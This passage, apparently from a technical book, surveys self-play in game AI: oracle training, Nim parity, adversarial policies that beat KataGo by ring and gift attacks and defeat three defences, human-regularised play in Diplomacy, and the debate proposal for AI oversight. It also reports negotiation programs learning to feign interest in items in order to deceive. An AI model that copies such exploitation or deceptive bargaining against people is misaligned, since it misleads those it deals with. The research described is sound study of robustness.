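Kong and colleagues then trained a second version of the program with help from the oracle. They left the self-play games, the search and the value targets as they were, and added a third term to the training loss:

L = L_policy + L_value + λ L_aux, with L_aux = −Σ_a q(a | s) log p(a | s)

Here p(a | s) is the probability that the network assigns to move a in position s, and q(a | s) is a target that divides almost all of its probability equally among the oracle's best moves. The constant λ weights the new term. If the oracle finds two winning moves, each has a target of nearly one half, and the network's loss falls as it shifts probability towards those moves.

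| Game | Best moves in full games, plain | Same, with oracle training | Best moves in sampled positions, plain | Same, with oracle training | Flawless games out of 60, with oracle training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 78.5% | 84.9% | 58.9% | 76.8% | 0 |
| Chomp, 9 by 10 | 60.9% | 94.8% | 50.0% | 100% | 34 |
| Chomp, 10 by 11 | 47.4% | 100% | 40.0% | 82.9% | 60 |

The oracle made the largest difference in Chomp. The network and the number of games were unchanged, so the plain program did poorly on the 10-by-11 board because its training targets weren't good enough, not because the network couldn't represent winning play from the start of the game. In Connect Four, the oracle only delayed the first mistake by four or five moves on average.

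This method is a diagnostic tool and does not solve the problem of reward specification. It needs a solver to supply the best moves, and anyone who has one could use it to play. For chess or Go, no solver can label the positions from a full game. Even for Chomp, the number of positions grows so quickly that the solver becomes too slow on larger boards.

### Champions and experts

The 10-by-11 program played 60 perfect games from the usual starting position but went wrong in six of 35 random positions. Zhou and Riis call a player a *champion* if it gets the best possible result against any opponent from the starting position, and an *expert* if it finds the best move in every position that can legally arise. A champion can do without much of an expert's knowledge by steering the game towards familiar positions.

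Their most extreme example is a game of Nim with one heap of two counters and, say, 100 heaps of one. The first player wins by taking both counters from the larger heap. Each turn after that removes one counter, so the first player is certain to take the last one. A program could become a champion at this game by memorizing that first move. But if the opponent had already removed some of the single counters, the program would need to know whether the number remaining was odd or even to decide whether to take one counter or both from the heap of two.

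Zhou and Riis trained AlphaZero-style programs on Nim with five, six and seven heaps, of sizes 1, 3, 5 and so on. They judged how good a champion each program was by its Elo rating against its own earlier versions, and how good an expert it was by comparing its network with the nim-sum rule.

| Heaps | Possible positions | Simulations per move | How often the value network identified the winner |
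|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 50 | 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | 60 | just over 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | 100 | about 50% |

With seven heaps, the value network did no better than chance, and the policy network's highest-rated move was correct about as often as a random move. Yet this program's rating also rose for about 420 rounds of training before levelling off. Its earlier versions were even worse, so it could beat them without any understanding of the game.

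Even the five-heap program had serious gaps. In the starting position, its network gave 97.9 percent probability to the winning move, which removes the whole heap of nine. But if the first player instead takes two counters from the heap of seven, leaving 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning reply cuts the 9 to 2. That leaves two equal heaps plus 1, 2 and 3, which is lost for the player to move. The network put 97.4 percent of its probability on cutting the 9 to 1. Its value estimate for that move was −0.99, close to certain defeat, but it gave the winning move so little probability that the search tried it in only about nine of more than four million simulations.

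This position is one legal move from the start, but the program almost always opened with a different move, so its training games would rarely have reached it.

Search can correct a less lopsided error. In a six-heap position where the network gave 47.4 percent to a losing move, the search had settled on the only winning move by 65,536 simulations.

### Why parity is hard to learn from game results

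The nim-sum depends on *parity*, meaning whether a number is odd or even. Changing one binary digit always changes the parity. In a row of 100 heaps that each hold one counter or none, a player who can see 99 of them cannot tell whether the total is odd or even. In chess and Go, by contrast, a player who can see most of the board can usually make a reasonable guess about who is winning.

Wrong labels are unusually harmful in Nim because two positions that differ by a single counter may have opposite values. Early in training, both players often blunder, so many positions are labeled with the wrong winner. In Go, similar positions tend to have similar values, so a network can average over them and many of the errors cancel. In Nim, averaging removes the difference that the network needs to learn. Zhou and Riis cite their earlier finding that, with a modest share of wrong labels, a network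 can do no better than guess the parity of even moderately long strings of digits.

Two further experiments tested whether the fault lay in the network or in the training method. The first replaced the network with a table that stores separate probabilities and a value for each position. With the same training on five heaps, the table's preferred moves were right about 80 percent of the time, roughly twice as often as the network's. The second kept the network but changed the rules so that each player could take counters only from certain heaps. Under these rules, the best strategy is to take one counter at a time to avoid running out of moves, and the network learned it within ten rounds of training.

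Zhou and Riis conclude that the main obstacle is the network's difficulty in representing parity. The table's results support this for the choice of moves, but the table was no better than the network at identifying the winner, and about a fifth of its moves were still wrong. A table can represent any answer exactly, so these errors must come from the training. The changed rules are weaker evidence because they make the game far easier in every respect. The right move is always to take one counter, and the player can find it without looking at the opponent's heaps.

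In Nim, Chomp and Connect Four, perfect play also earns the highest possible reward, so the reward is sound. AlphaGo's slack moves were different because they gave up points that its reward did not count. In these three games, the mistakes arise later, when imperfect players turn the reward into labels for individual positions or when a network generalizes from those labels. The Chomp experiment is mainly evidence of a problem with the labels, and the Nim experiment is mainly evidence of a problem with the network. Both conclusions may be correct, since the experiments used different games and different kinds of network.

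### Chess positions with a known answer

Chess has *endgame tables*, similar to Chinook's database for checkers, that cover every position with up to a certain number of pieces. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) used these tables to grade moves from recorded human games. The grades are exact apart from some details of the drawing rules, whereas an ordinary chess program's evaluation of a move is usually not guaranteed to be correct.

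The same tables can grade a program's moves if the program does not consult them. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the AlphaZero method, can look up endgame tables while it plays. These lookups can prevent its network's mistakes in those endings from losing games, so a win rate that includes them is weak evidence of what the network has learned.

In positions with more pieces, a forced checkmate can serve as the oracle, because anyone can verify it by checking every reply. Zhou and Riis describe a position from a game between Leela and Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program, in which White could force checkmate in five moves. Leela's network gave the first move of the mate a probability of 16.5 percent and gave a rook check 35.9 percent. Leela had not found the mate after searching more than a million positions, though Zhou and Riis say a conventional search would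 typically find it almost at once.

*Chess AI* (2021) reports a similar failure on a composed puzzle. Leela examined 60 million positions without finding the forced mate. It spent 92.5 percent of this search on a tempting capture and 7.4 percent on the check that begins the solution. Leela's training never rewarded it for solving puzzles, so the composed position is weak evidence of how it performs in ordinary games. The position against Stockfish is stronger evidence because it came from an ordinary game.

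Some mistakes can be found without knowing a position's true value. A chess position without castling rights has the same value as its mirror image, and a position with only one legal move has the same value for the same player after that move. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) describes such tests for Leela. If two evaluations that should match differ, at least one must be wrong, but matching evaluations can still both be wrong by the same amount.

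### The narrow range of self-play

These gaps are consistent with Tesauro's 1995 warning that self-play in games without dice may cover too narrow a range of positions to expose a poor strategy. He suggested starting each training game from a random position or choosing moves partly at random.

AlphaGo Zero did the second of these, but this mostly adds variety among moves the program was already likely to play, since a move with very low probability remains unlikely. Random choices also cannot produce a long plan that makes sense only against one particular weakness. Finding such a plan takes a deliberate search, which is the purpose of an attack test.

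### An opponent trained only to beat KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs to exploit KataGo. They used much the same method that had produced KataGo, with two changes. The attacker played a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so it could plan to exploit mistakes that a good opponent would not make. The attacker could feed positions to the network and see the output but had no access to the weights.

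The attacker started with random weights and would have lost every game to the full program. Wang and colleagues therefore first matched it against early versions of KataGo. Each time the attacker won often enough, they moved it on to a later version or let KataGo search more.

The first attacker exploited the scoring rules. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the computer rules that KataGo used, a player gets no points for an area that still contains enemy stones, even hopeless ones. The attacker secured a small corner and left stray stones in KataGo's territory. KataGo then passed too early, and the attacker passed too and won on points. It won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search. After Wang and colleagues barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

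They repeated the training against this protected version and got a very different attacker. It won all 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. When KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, enough by their estimate to make it much stronger than any human, the attacker won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against the original version and 95.7 percent against the protected one. More search helped KataGo, but even at ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a powerful home computer, the attacker won 72 percent of 50 games.

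Training the attacker took about 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo, and the attacker never became good at Go. The results form a cycle, in which the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and even human amateurs beat the attacker. Czarnecki and colleagues' spinning top suggests that such cycles are rare among very strong players, but the attacker is far weaker than KataGo in general, so a search for opponents of KataGo's own standard would not have found this cycle.

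### The ring error

In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group around some of the attacker's stones, and gradually surrounds the ring from the outside. KataGo could save the group if it responded in time, but it typically estimates its own chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the attacker captures the ring.

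Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and co-author of the study, learned the method from the attacker's games and used it without a computer's help. On a public Go server, he won more than 90 percent of his games against a highly ranked KataGo program run by someone else. He won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the method against several other leading Go programs.

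The computer attacker did much worse against programs it had not trained on, winning 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo. It still chose its moves by predicting how KataGo would reply. People could adapt the attack to each opponent, and their success shows that these programs share a general error in judging rings and that the attack does not rely on one memorized sequence of moves.

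Researchers can also look for weak points without training an attacker. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches directly for situations where a program plays badly. It works with any type of program and needs much less computation than the Go attack.

### Three attempts at a defence

KataGo's developers began training it against the ring attack in December 2022. They started 0.08 percent of its self-play games from positions where the attack was already under way, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker soon stopped winning. In one test against a network from May 2023, it lost all 50 games even though KataGo searched only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47 percent of 400 games against the same network, which now searched 4,096 positions per move. It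 again won by capturing rings.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested newer versions of this defence and two others. For the second defence, they alternated between training KataGo against an attacker and training the attacker against the improved KataGo, for nine rounds. The third defence was a different type of network. KataGo and most similar programs use convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbouring areas of the board. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local test for whether a group is safe, which fails on large groups. Because of this, they trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. With enough search, the program reached the level of top human players, and it won two of three games against professionals.

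New attackers beat all three defences.

| Defence | Attack | Positions searched per move by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 network | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 network | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 network | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
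| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which does not use a ring, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, as if it could then take one back. Most Go rule sets forbid a move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board, and the attacker arranges the stones so that this rule blocks the recapture. A group that seemed dead then survives. The network trained under this rule and receives the moves it forbids as input, but still makes this mistake.

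The defences did make attacks need more computing, and the separately trained attacker in the table had almost no success once its opponent searched more. They also worked well against attacks the program had already met, and after nine rounds it lost only a few percent of its games against the earlier attackers. But attackers could beat it again by changing the size of the ring or the stones inside it, even though people find these variations equally easy to handle. In those nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to defend against them, which limited how many kinds the program could practise against.

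The vision transformer rules out convolutional networks as the only cause. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely explanation, because a program that always meets an opponent with its own strength and habits has little incentive to explore. Their explanation is close to Tesauro's warning, but they reached it by elimination and could not exclude a more general weakness of neural networks. The repeated failures after training on rings suggest that more examples alone may not be enough. Researchers could test the self-play explanation by training a Go program with a method that seeks varied opponents, such as a league, and then attacking it. Tseng and colleagues propose such methods but did not try them.

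The newest network in these tests dates from May 2024. KataGo's training continued to include new attack positions as people found them, so the win rates in the table may not apply to later versions. A later network that beats an existing attacker could still lose to a new one, as each of these defences did.

### Whether rare positions matter

There is good evidence that these positions almost never occur in normal play. KataGo has been public since 2019, and professionals and amateurs constantly use it to practise and analyse games. Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited either weakness before their attackers did. Players can still learn a great deal from KataGo about whether a move in an ordinary game was good, and for that purpose the small share of training games devoted to rings is reasonable.

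The reply does not apply to the oracle tests. The Connect Four and Chomp programs made their mistakes in their own games from the normal starting position, often on the first move. Any opponent could exploit the Nim program's worst error after one unusual opening.

How often a position occurs in Go depends on the opponent, because the players choose where to take the game. Rings were rare while nobody knew that they worked. Once Pelrine had studied the attacker's games, he could make rings on purpose and win nine times out of ten. A win rate against ordinary opponents therefore predicts the results of further games against ordinary opponents fairly well, but not of games against someone who has studied how to beat the program.

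## Human moves and expert scores as training signals

A program that learns only from its own games depends on what occurs in those games. Records of human play also provide training data, with a target for every move instead of one result per game.

In chess or Go, human games can speed up training, because a network that imitates experts starts with a rough guide to which moves to consider. The goal is still to win, so designers can leave out the human games if the program can find good moves without them. In a game with partners or several players, the goal may depend on how humans behave. A bridge program needs to make bids that its human partner will understand, and it can't learn which bids those are by playing only with copies of itself.

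### Recording an expert's judgment

The most direct way to record an expert's opinion of a move is to ask for a number. Tesauro and Sejnowski, in *A 'Neural' Network that Learns to Play Backgammon*, trained a network on 3,202 positions in which Tesauro, a strong player, had scored moves from −100 for the worst to +100 for the best. A backgammon roll typically allows about 20 moves, so he left most unscored. The training procedure assigned random scores between −65 and +35 to some of these, on the assumption that an unscored move was more likely to be bad than good.

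The best network won nearly 60 percent of its games against Gammontool, a commercial program, though it made serious blunders. A similar network beat Tesauro by 11 games to 9, but it blundered badly in nine of the 20 games and won five of those through lucky dice. Tesauro and Sejnowski estimated its true chance of beating an expert at 35 to 40 percent.

In *Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training*, Tesauro argued against asking experts for scores, because experts in many fields routinely choose between alternatives but don't think in absolute scores. He therefore recorded only the move the expert played, and trained the network to prefer the resulting position to each position that the other legal moves would have produced.

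The network gives each position a score f. Its output for a pair of positions a and b amounts to

P(a is better than b) = 1 / (1 + e^{−(f(a) − f(b))})

This has the same form as the Elo formula, with positions in place of players. If f(a) is 0.8 and f(b) is 0.3, the output is 0.62. If the expert chose b, the target is 0, so training lowers the score of a and raises the score of b. One choice among 20 moves gives 19 such comparisons. The expert doesn't have to say how much better the chosen move is. Because every position has a single score, the network's rankings can't form a cycle.

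The new network was trained on 400 games in which Tesauro played both sides. In the largest and hardest category of positions, it chose his move 65 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for a network trained on scores. It won 64 percent of its games against Gammontool and 42 percent against Tesauro, compared with 59 and about 35 percent for the earlier network. The two networks also used different board representations, so the change of training target may not account for the whole improvement.

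### Neurogammon and TD-Gammon

Neurogammon, which learned from expert data, won the backgammon competition at the first Computer Olympiad with five wins and no losses. Tesauro (1989) reports in *Neurogammon Wins Computer Olympiad* that it was the first learning program to win a tournament. Neurogammon was a strong benchmark for TD-Gammon.

Tesauro trained two groups of networks with the same description of the board, one on more than 15,000 positions with expert choices and the other through self-play. The table gives each group's best result against Gammontool, along with results for programs that also received expert-designed *features*. A feature is a quantity calculated from the board, such as the chance that the opponent will hit an exposed piece.

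| Training | Input | Wins against Gammontool |
|---|---|---|
| Expert choices | Raw board | 59.4% |
| Results of self-play | Raw board | 66.2% |
| Expert choices (Neurogammon) | Board and expert features | 65% |
| Results of self-play | Board and expert features | 73% |

Tesauro estimated that a decent intermediate player would win about 60 percent of games against Gammontool and an expert about 75 percent. When the two best raw-board networks played each other, the one trained on results won 55 percent of 10,000 games. After about 200,000 training games, it also won 50 percent of its games against Neurogammon. The network that combined self-play with Neurogammon's features won nearly 60 percent of its games against Neurogammon.

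Human knowledge helped both methods in different ways. A network trained on recorded moves learns to imitate experts, so their mistakes become training targets. When the network is given hand-designed features instead, it learns from the results of games how much weight to give each one. Tesauro had reason to be wary of recorded moves, since backgammon experts had abandoned many beliefs that they had once held almost unanimously.

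Networks trained on expert choices also favoured blocking strategies, as human experts did, and these often led to complicated positions that the networks evaluated poorly. Networks trained on game results favoured racing and direct attacks, and their training had at least included the positions that this style produced.

The two training sets differed greatly in size. At 50 to 60 moves per game, 200,000 games of self-play contain more than ten million positions, several hundred times as many as the expert set. More expert examples might have narrowed the gap, but people would have had to supply them, whereas self-play needs only computing time to produce positions.

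The results also depended on the choice of test. Tesauro measured how often each network agreed with his own choice of move in 248 racing positions, where the two sides have passed each other, and the self-taught networks scored slightly lower. He pointed out that this test favoured the networks trained on his moves, because they could have learned his stylistic preferences and consistent mistakes. In the simplest endgames, where exact tables supplied the right answers, the larger self-taught networks did as well as the networks trained on his moves.

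### Predicting professional moves in Go

Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014) trained a network to predict the moves of Go professionals. It chose the professional's move in 55 percent of positions, as often as a human player ranked 6 dan. Without any search, it won 97 percent of its games against GnuGo, a traditional Go program. Imitation alone could therefore produce a good player. AlphaGo's training also began with human play, using 30 million expert positions.

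In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues directly tested whether better prediction of human moves means better play. They trained one network on human expert games and another of identical design through self-play. The human-trained network started out stronger and remained better at predicting professional moves. Even at its best, the self-taught network's first choice matched the professional's in only about half of the positions. But it defeated the human-trained player within 24 hours of training, and it became better at predicting who had won the professionals' games.

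AlphaGo Zero agreed with professionals no more often than the 6-dan player, although the two figures come from different collections of games. To see why, suppose each position has one best move and professionals find it in 60 of 100 positions. A perfect imitator would agree with them in all 100, while a perfect player would agree only in the 60 where they were right. A beginner might agree in 20. The agreement rate rises as a beginner learns, but near expert level it must eventually fall if the player keeps improving.

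Real positions often have several equally good moves, which lowers agreement further even when neither side makes a mistake. A disagreement can mean that the program erred, that the professional erred, or that both moves were fine, and the agreement rate treats all three cases the same. The rate is a reasonable proxy for move quality among players weaker than the experts, but a poor one for comparing players stronger than the experts.

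Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) quotes the computer scientist Satinder Singh's conclusion that programs based on reinforcement learning "can perform much better than those that rely on human expertise". *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that none of the human data was necessary. These conclusions don't imply that human experts were wrong about most things, since Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero, which never saw a human chess game, rediscovered the twelve most popular human openings and played each of them frequently in training.

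Human moves can also train a network to propose candidates for a search. The original AlphaGo's search worked better with the network that imitated humans than with the stronger network trained on game results. Silver and colleagues suggested that people consider a varied set of promising moves, while training on results concentrates on one. A network that is almost certain of its first choice gives the search few alternatives to compare.

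### What AlphaStar took from human games

In StarCraft II, a program may need to take thousands of correct actions before a new strategy helps it win. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of a program that has learned to fight with ground units. If it builds a few aircraft and uses them badly, it will lose more often, so training makes it less likely to build them. Random variation is very unlikely to produce the whole sequence of actions needed to make aircraft useful.

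The researchers therefore trained AlphaStar's first networks to imitate 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22 percent. Imitation alone produced a program rated above 84 percent of ranked players. During the later training on wins and losses, the researchers penalized AlphaStar when its action probabilities differed from those of the imitation network. They also sometimes gave it extra reward for following a plan taken from a human game, such as the order of the first 20 buildings and units.

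Vinyals and colleagues measured the effect of these choices in a smaller experiment on one map, with one of the game's three factions.

| Use of human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, without training on results | 936 |
| Imitation, then training on results | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for leaving human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following human plans | 1,540 |

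On this scale, a program that never acts scores zero and the game's own "very easy" computer opponent scores 418, so the program without human data was still close to useless when the experiment ended. Starting from human play and then training only on results scored just 84 points more than imitation alone. Adding the penalty gained another 380 points, which corresponds to an expected score of about 90 percent against the version without it. Most of the benefit from training on results therefore appeared only when the penalty kept the program from losing the variety in human play.

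This experiment limited training to ten billion steps, so it does not prove that a program could never learn StarCraft II without human games. Ataraxos and the Generals.io program used only self-play to learn strategy games with hidden information. AlphaStar used human data to explore the game, and although part of that data entered the training objective as a penalty, success still meant winning.

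### Conventions that only copies share

An equilibrium policy is safe in a two-player zero-sum game, but it loses that safety when players must cooperate, because a plan that works perfectly between two copies of the policy can fail with a partner who plays in unexpected ways.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues illustrate this with a game in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020). Two players who can't communicate each choose one of ten levers. If they choose the same lever, both receive its reward, and otherwise they get nothing. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth.

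Self-play will settle on one of the nine better levers, since two copies that both choose it receive the maximum reward. But a program trained separately may settle on a different one. If each program settles on one of the nine at random during training, they match one time in nine, for an average reward of 0.11. They would do much better if both chose the tenth lever, the only one that stands out, and received 0.9.

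Hu and colleagues turned this idea into a training method. In each game, they shuffled the labels of things that the rules treat identically, separately for each partner. If a program always chose "lever three", its partner's lever three would usually be a different lever. Only strategies that do not depend on arbitrary labels continue to earn a high reward.

Researchers tested the method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. Two copies of a program could agree that a hint about red means "discard your oldest card", but because the colours are interchangeable, a separately trained program could use a different colour for the same message. A strong self-play program scored about 24 points out of 25 with a copy of itself, but only about 2.5 with programs trained separately by the same method.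 The best version trained with shuffled colours scored about 22 with separately trained partners. In a small test with 20 people, it averaged about 16 points, compared with about 9 for the ordinary self-play program.

Carroll, Shah and colleagues compared self-play with training on human behaviour in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). They used a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen and earn a joint reward for each soup they serve. In a narrow ring-shaped kitchen, cooks who walk in opposite directions block each other. Two copies of a program can learn to circle clockwise without learning what to do when a partner comes the other way.

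The researchers recorded pairs of people playing a cooking game and trained a network to imitate them. They then trained a second program with this imitation as its partner. Programs trained by self-play did very well with their own copies but much worse with a separate model of human play. The program trained with the imitation did better with that model. Tests with real people showed the same pattern, though less strongly. The imitation network didn't play the game particularly well, but it was a useful training partner because its mistakes resembled human ones.

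More varied training can reduce the need for human recordings. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of programs by self-play on a vast number of automatically generated kitchen layouts. A habit that suits only one layout fails in most others, so the programs had to learn more general ways of cooperating. They worked better with people than programs trained by competing methods did.

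Shuffling labels or varying kitchens cannot teach a program which arbitrary conventions people have already adopted. Drivers could keep to the left or the right equally well, and a program can learn which side a country uses only from information about that country. Experienced Hanabi players also have such conventions. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) tests programs with partners modelled on a large collection of human Hanabi games. It gives developers only 3,079 of those games to learn from and withholds the partner models so that nobody can train directly against them.

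### Diplomacy without human games

Diplomacy combines cooperation with competition. Seven players control the great powers of Europe before the First World War. They write their orders secretly and reveal them at the same time. Armies are equally strong, so an attack usually needs support from another unit, often another player's. In *no-press* Diplomacy, the players can't talk and must infer each other's intentions from their moves.

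*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, a program trained without human games. A player may have more than 10²⁰ combinations of orders on a turn, so DORA also had to learn which ones to consider. In a two-player version with only France and Austria, DORA became stronger than expert humans.

The same approach gave a different result with seven players. Seven equally strong players should each receive one-seventh of the total score, or about 14 percent. A single DORA among six programs that had learned from human games scored less than this. A single human-trained program among six copies of DORA did much worse, so DORA was not simply a weak player. Bakhtin and colleagues took these results as strong evidence that self-play in Diplomacy can reach different equilibria, and that a program could play one of them well without being ready for human opponents.

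### Keeping a policy close to human play

A program that only imitates people inherits their mistakes, and one that only maximizes its reward may lose touch with their conventions. Jacob, Wu and colleagues combined the two aims in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021). Let τ(a) be the probability that a human would play move a, as estimated by an imitation network, and let Q(a) be the expected reward of the move. The program chooses the policy π that maximizes

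Σ_a π(a) Q(a) − λ Σ_a π(a) ln(π(a)/τ(a))

The first sum is the expected reward. The second is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is zero when π equals τ and grows as π differs more from τ. The constant λ determines how heavily the objective penalizes departures from human play.

At the best policy, moving a little probability from one move to another can't increase the total. This means that Q(a) − λ ln(π(a)/τ(a)) must be the same for every move with a positive human probability. Rearranging gives the solution

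π(a) = τ(a) e^{Q(a)/λ} / Σ_b τ(b) e^{Q(b)/λ}

The program starts with the probability that a human would play each move and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the move's expected reward. For example, people might play move A 90 percent of the time and move B 10 percent, with expected rewards of 0 for A and 1 for B.

| λ | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
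| 1 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.94 |

When λ is 1, the weights are 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for A and 0.1 × 2.72 = 0.27 for B, and dividing by their total gives probabilities of 0.77 and 0.23. The expected reward is 0.23 and the penalty is 0.07, which leaves a score of 0.16. Copying the human probabilities would score 0.10, and always playing B would score 1 − 2.30 = −1.30. When λ is 0.2, the factor for B becomes e⁵, or about 148, which far outweighs the human preference for A. The two moves are equally likely when λ is about 0.46.

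The formula can suppress a good move that people overlook. If the human probability of B were 0.1 percent instead of 10 percent, the program would play B only 13 percent of the time, even with λ at 0.2. If the human probability were zero, the program would never play B. This would seriously handicap a Go program that could otherwise surpass human experts. In Diplomacy, people may not understand a move that no human would make, so the restriction can be worthwhile.

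Jacob and colleagues tested the method in chess, Go and no-press Diplomacy. In chess and Go, search with this penalty played better and predicted human moves more accurately than the imitation network alone. The imitation network apparently missed some things that human players noticed by looking ahead. In Diplomacy, the method predicted human moves as well as imitation did and played much better.

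A Diplomacy program also has to model the other six players, since the value of its orders depends on theirs. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained Diplodocus by self-play with the human penalty included. During planning, the program modelled players with a range of λ values, because some people calculate more carefully than others. It chose its own orders with a low λ, so it could make good moves while still modelling everyone else as human-like.

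Two versions of Diplodocus entered a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Both had a higher average score than every human who played more than two games, and they came first and third in an Elo ranking. They outscored these players while staying near human conventions. DORA also played but averaged about 13 percent of the score and ranked far below both versions of Diplodocus. This fits the earlier evidence that self-play from scratch had not prepared it for human opponents.

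In *DipLLM*, Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) later applied the same objective to a language model, fine-tuning it to choose orders one unit at a time with training targets based on a human-regularized equilibrium. They report that it outplayed Cicero, a leading Diplomacy program from Meta, after training on 1.5 percent as much data. The comparison was between programs, so it doesn't show how well the model cooperates with people.

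### Negotiating in a human language

English is a much larger set of conventions than any used in Hanabi, and reward alone does little to make a program follow them. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues encountered this problem in *Deal or No Deal?* (2017). They trained programs to divide books, hats and balls between two players who valued them differently and did not know each other's values. The programs first imitated 5,808 human negotiations, then practised against another program and were rewarded according to the value of the items they obtained.

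When both programs learned from these rewards, their messages drifted away from English, because a private code earned the same reward as grammatical sentences if it led to an equally good deal. Lewis and colleagues therefore kept one program fixed as an imitation of human negotiators and trained only the other. They also kept mixing in training on the human dialogues. The fixed partner worked much like the imitation cook in Overcooked, since messages that a human-like partner couldn't follow were unlikely to earn a good deal.

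These measures preserved the language but did not make the negotiation honest. The programs sometimes pretended to want an item that was worthless to them so that they could later concede it, a tactic the researchers had not programmed.

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models with strategic reasoning* (2022) describes Cicero, Meta's agent for the full version of Diplomacy, in which players negotiate privately between turns. A planning component used search regularized toward human play to choose Cicero's orders and predict those of the other players. A language model trained on messages from about 40,000 human games then wrote messages consistent with these plans, and filters removed many that were nonsensical or strategically harmful. Meta did not train the language model to maximize Cicero's score, so this objective could not cause its messages to drift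 from English.

In 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero averaged 25.8 percent of the score, compared with 12.4 percent for its 82 human opponents, and ranked in the top 10 percent of those who played more than one game. These figures do not separate its planning from its conversation. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) examined both in about two dozen further games. Cicero again outplayed its human opponents, but it was poor at persuasion and deception, and the researchers attributed its success mainly to strategy.

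## Games in which a judge decides the winner

The rules of Diplomacy determined Cicero's score regardless of how it negotiated. In a debate, by contrast, almost any statement is a legal move and a judge picks the winner, so what a program learns by self-play depends on whether the arguments that persuade the judge are good.

### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this kind of self-play as a way for people to supervise programs with more knowledge than they have. Two copies of a program each answer a question, then take turns making short statements until a human judge picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, so each copy is trained to maximize its chance of winning.

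Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, argue about where the judge should go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, Bob wins. The debate follows one line of argument and leaves out all others about the two places. A debater also loses if she abandons her first answer, for example by switching from Alaska to Hawaii.

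A Go novice can't tell whether AlphaZero's opening move is good, but can count the score after two copies of AlphaZero play the game out from it. Irving and colleagues therefore describe AlphaZero as a debate in which the rules of Go replace the human judge. The analogy is imperfect because a human verdict may be mistaken, whereas a score in Go is exact.

The proposal depends on the assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a liar should expect the opponent to expose the lie, and the best policy is to argue honestly. Both debaters may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood. Irving and colleagues treat the assumption as something to test. It could fail because people tend to accept weak arguments for what they already believe, or because a debate about a long mathematical proof may narrow to a step the judge doesn't understand.

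### What a limited judge can settle

Complexity theory classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. Irving and colleagues used it to work out how far debate could expand the range of questions a judge can decide. In their analysis, they replaced the human judge with an algorithm whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.

On its own, such a judge can answer only questions that are easy to compute. If one program proposes a solution, the judge can also settle questions whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, such as sudoku puzzles. If two opposing debaters play perfectly, the judge can settle any question that a computer could answer with a moderate amount of memory, however long the calculation would take. Computer scientists call this class of questions PSPACE, and it includes perfect play in a version of Go with a reasonable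 limit on the number of moves.

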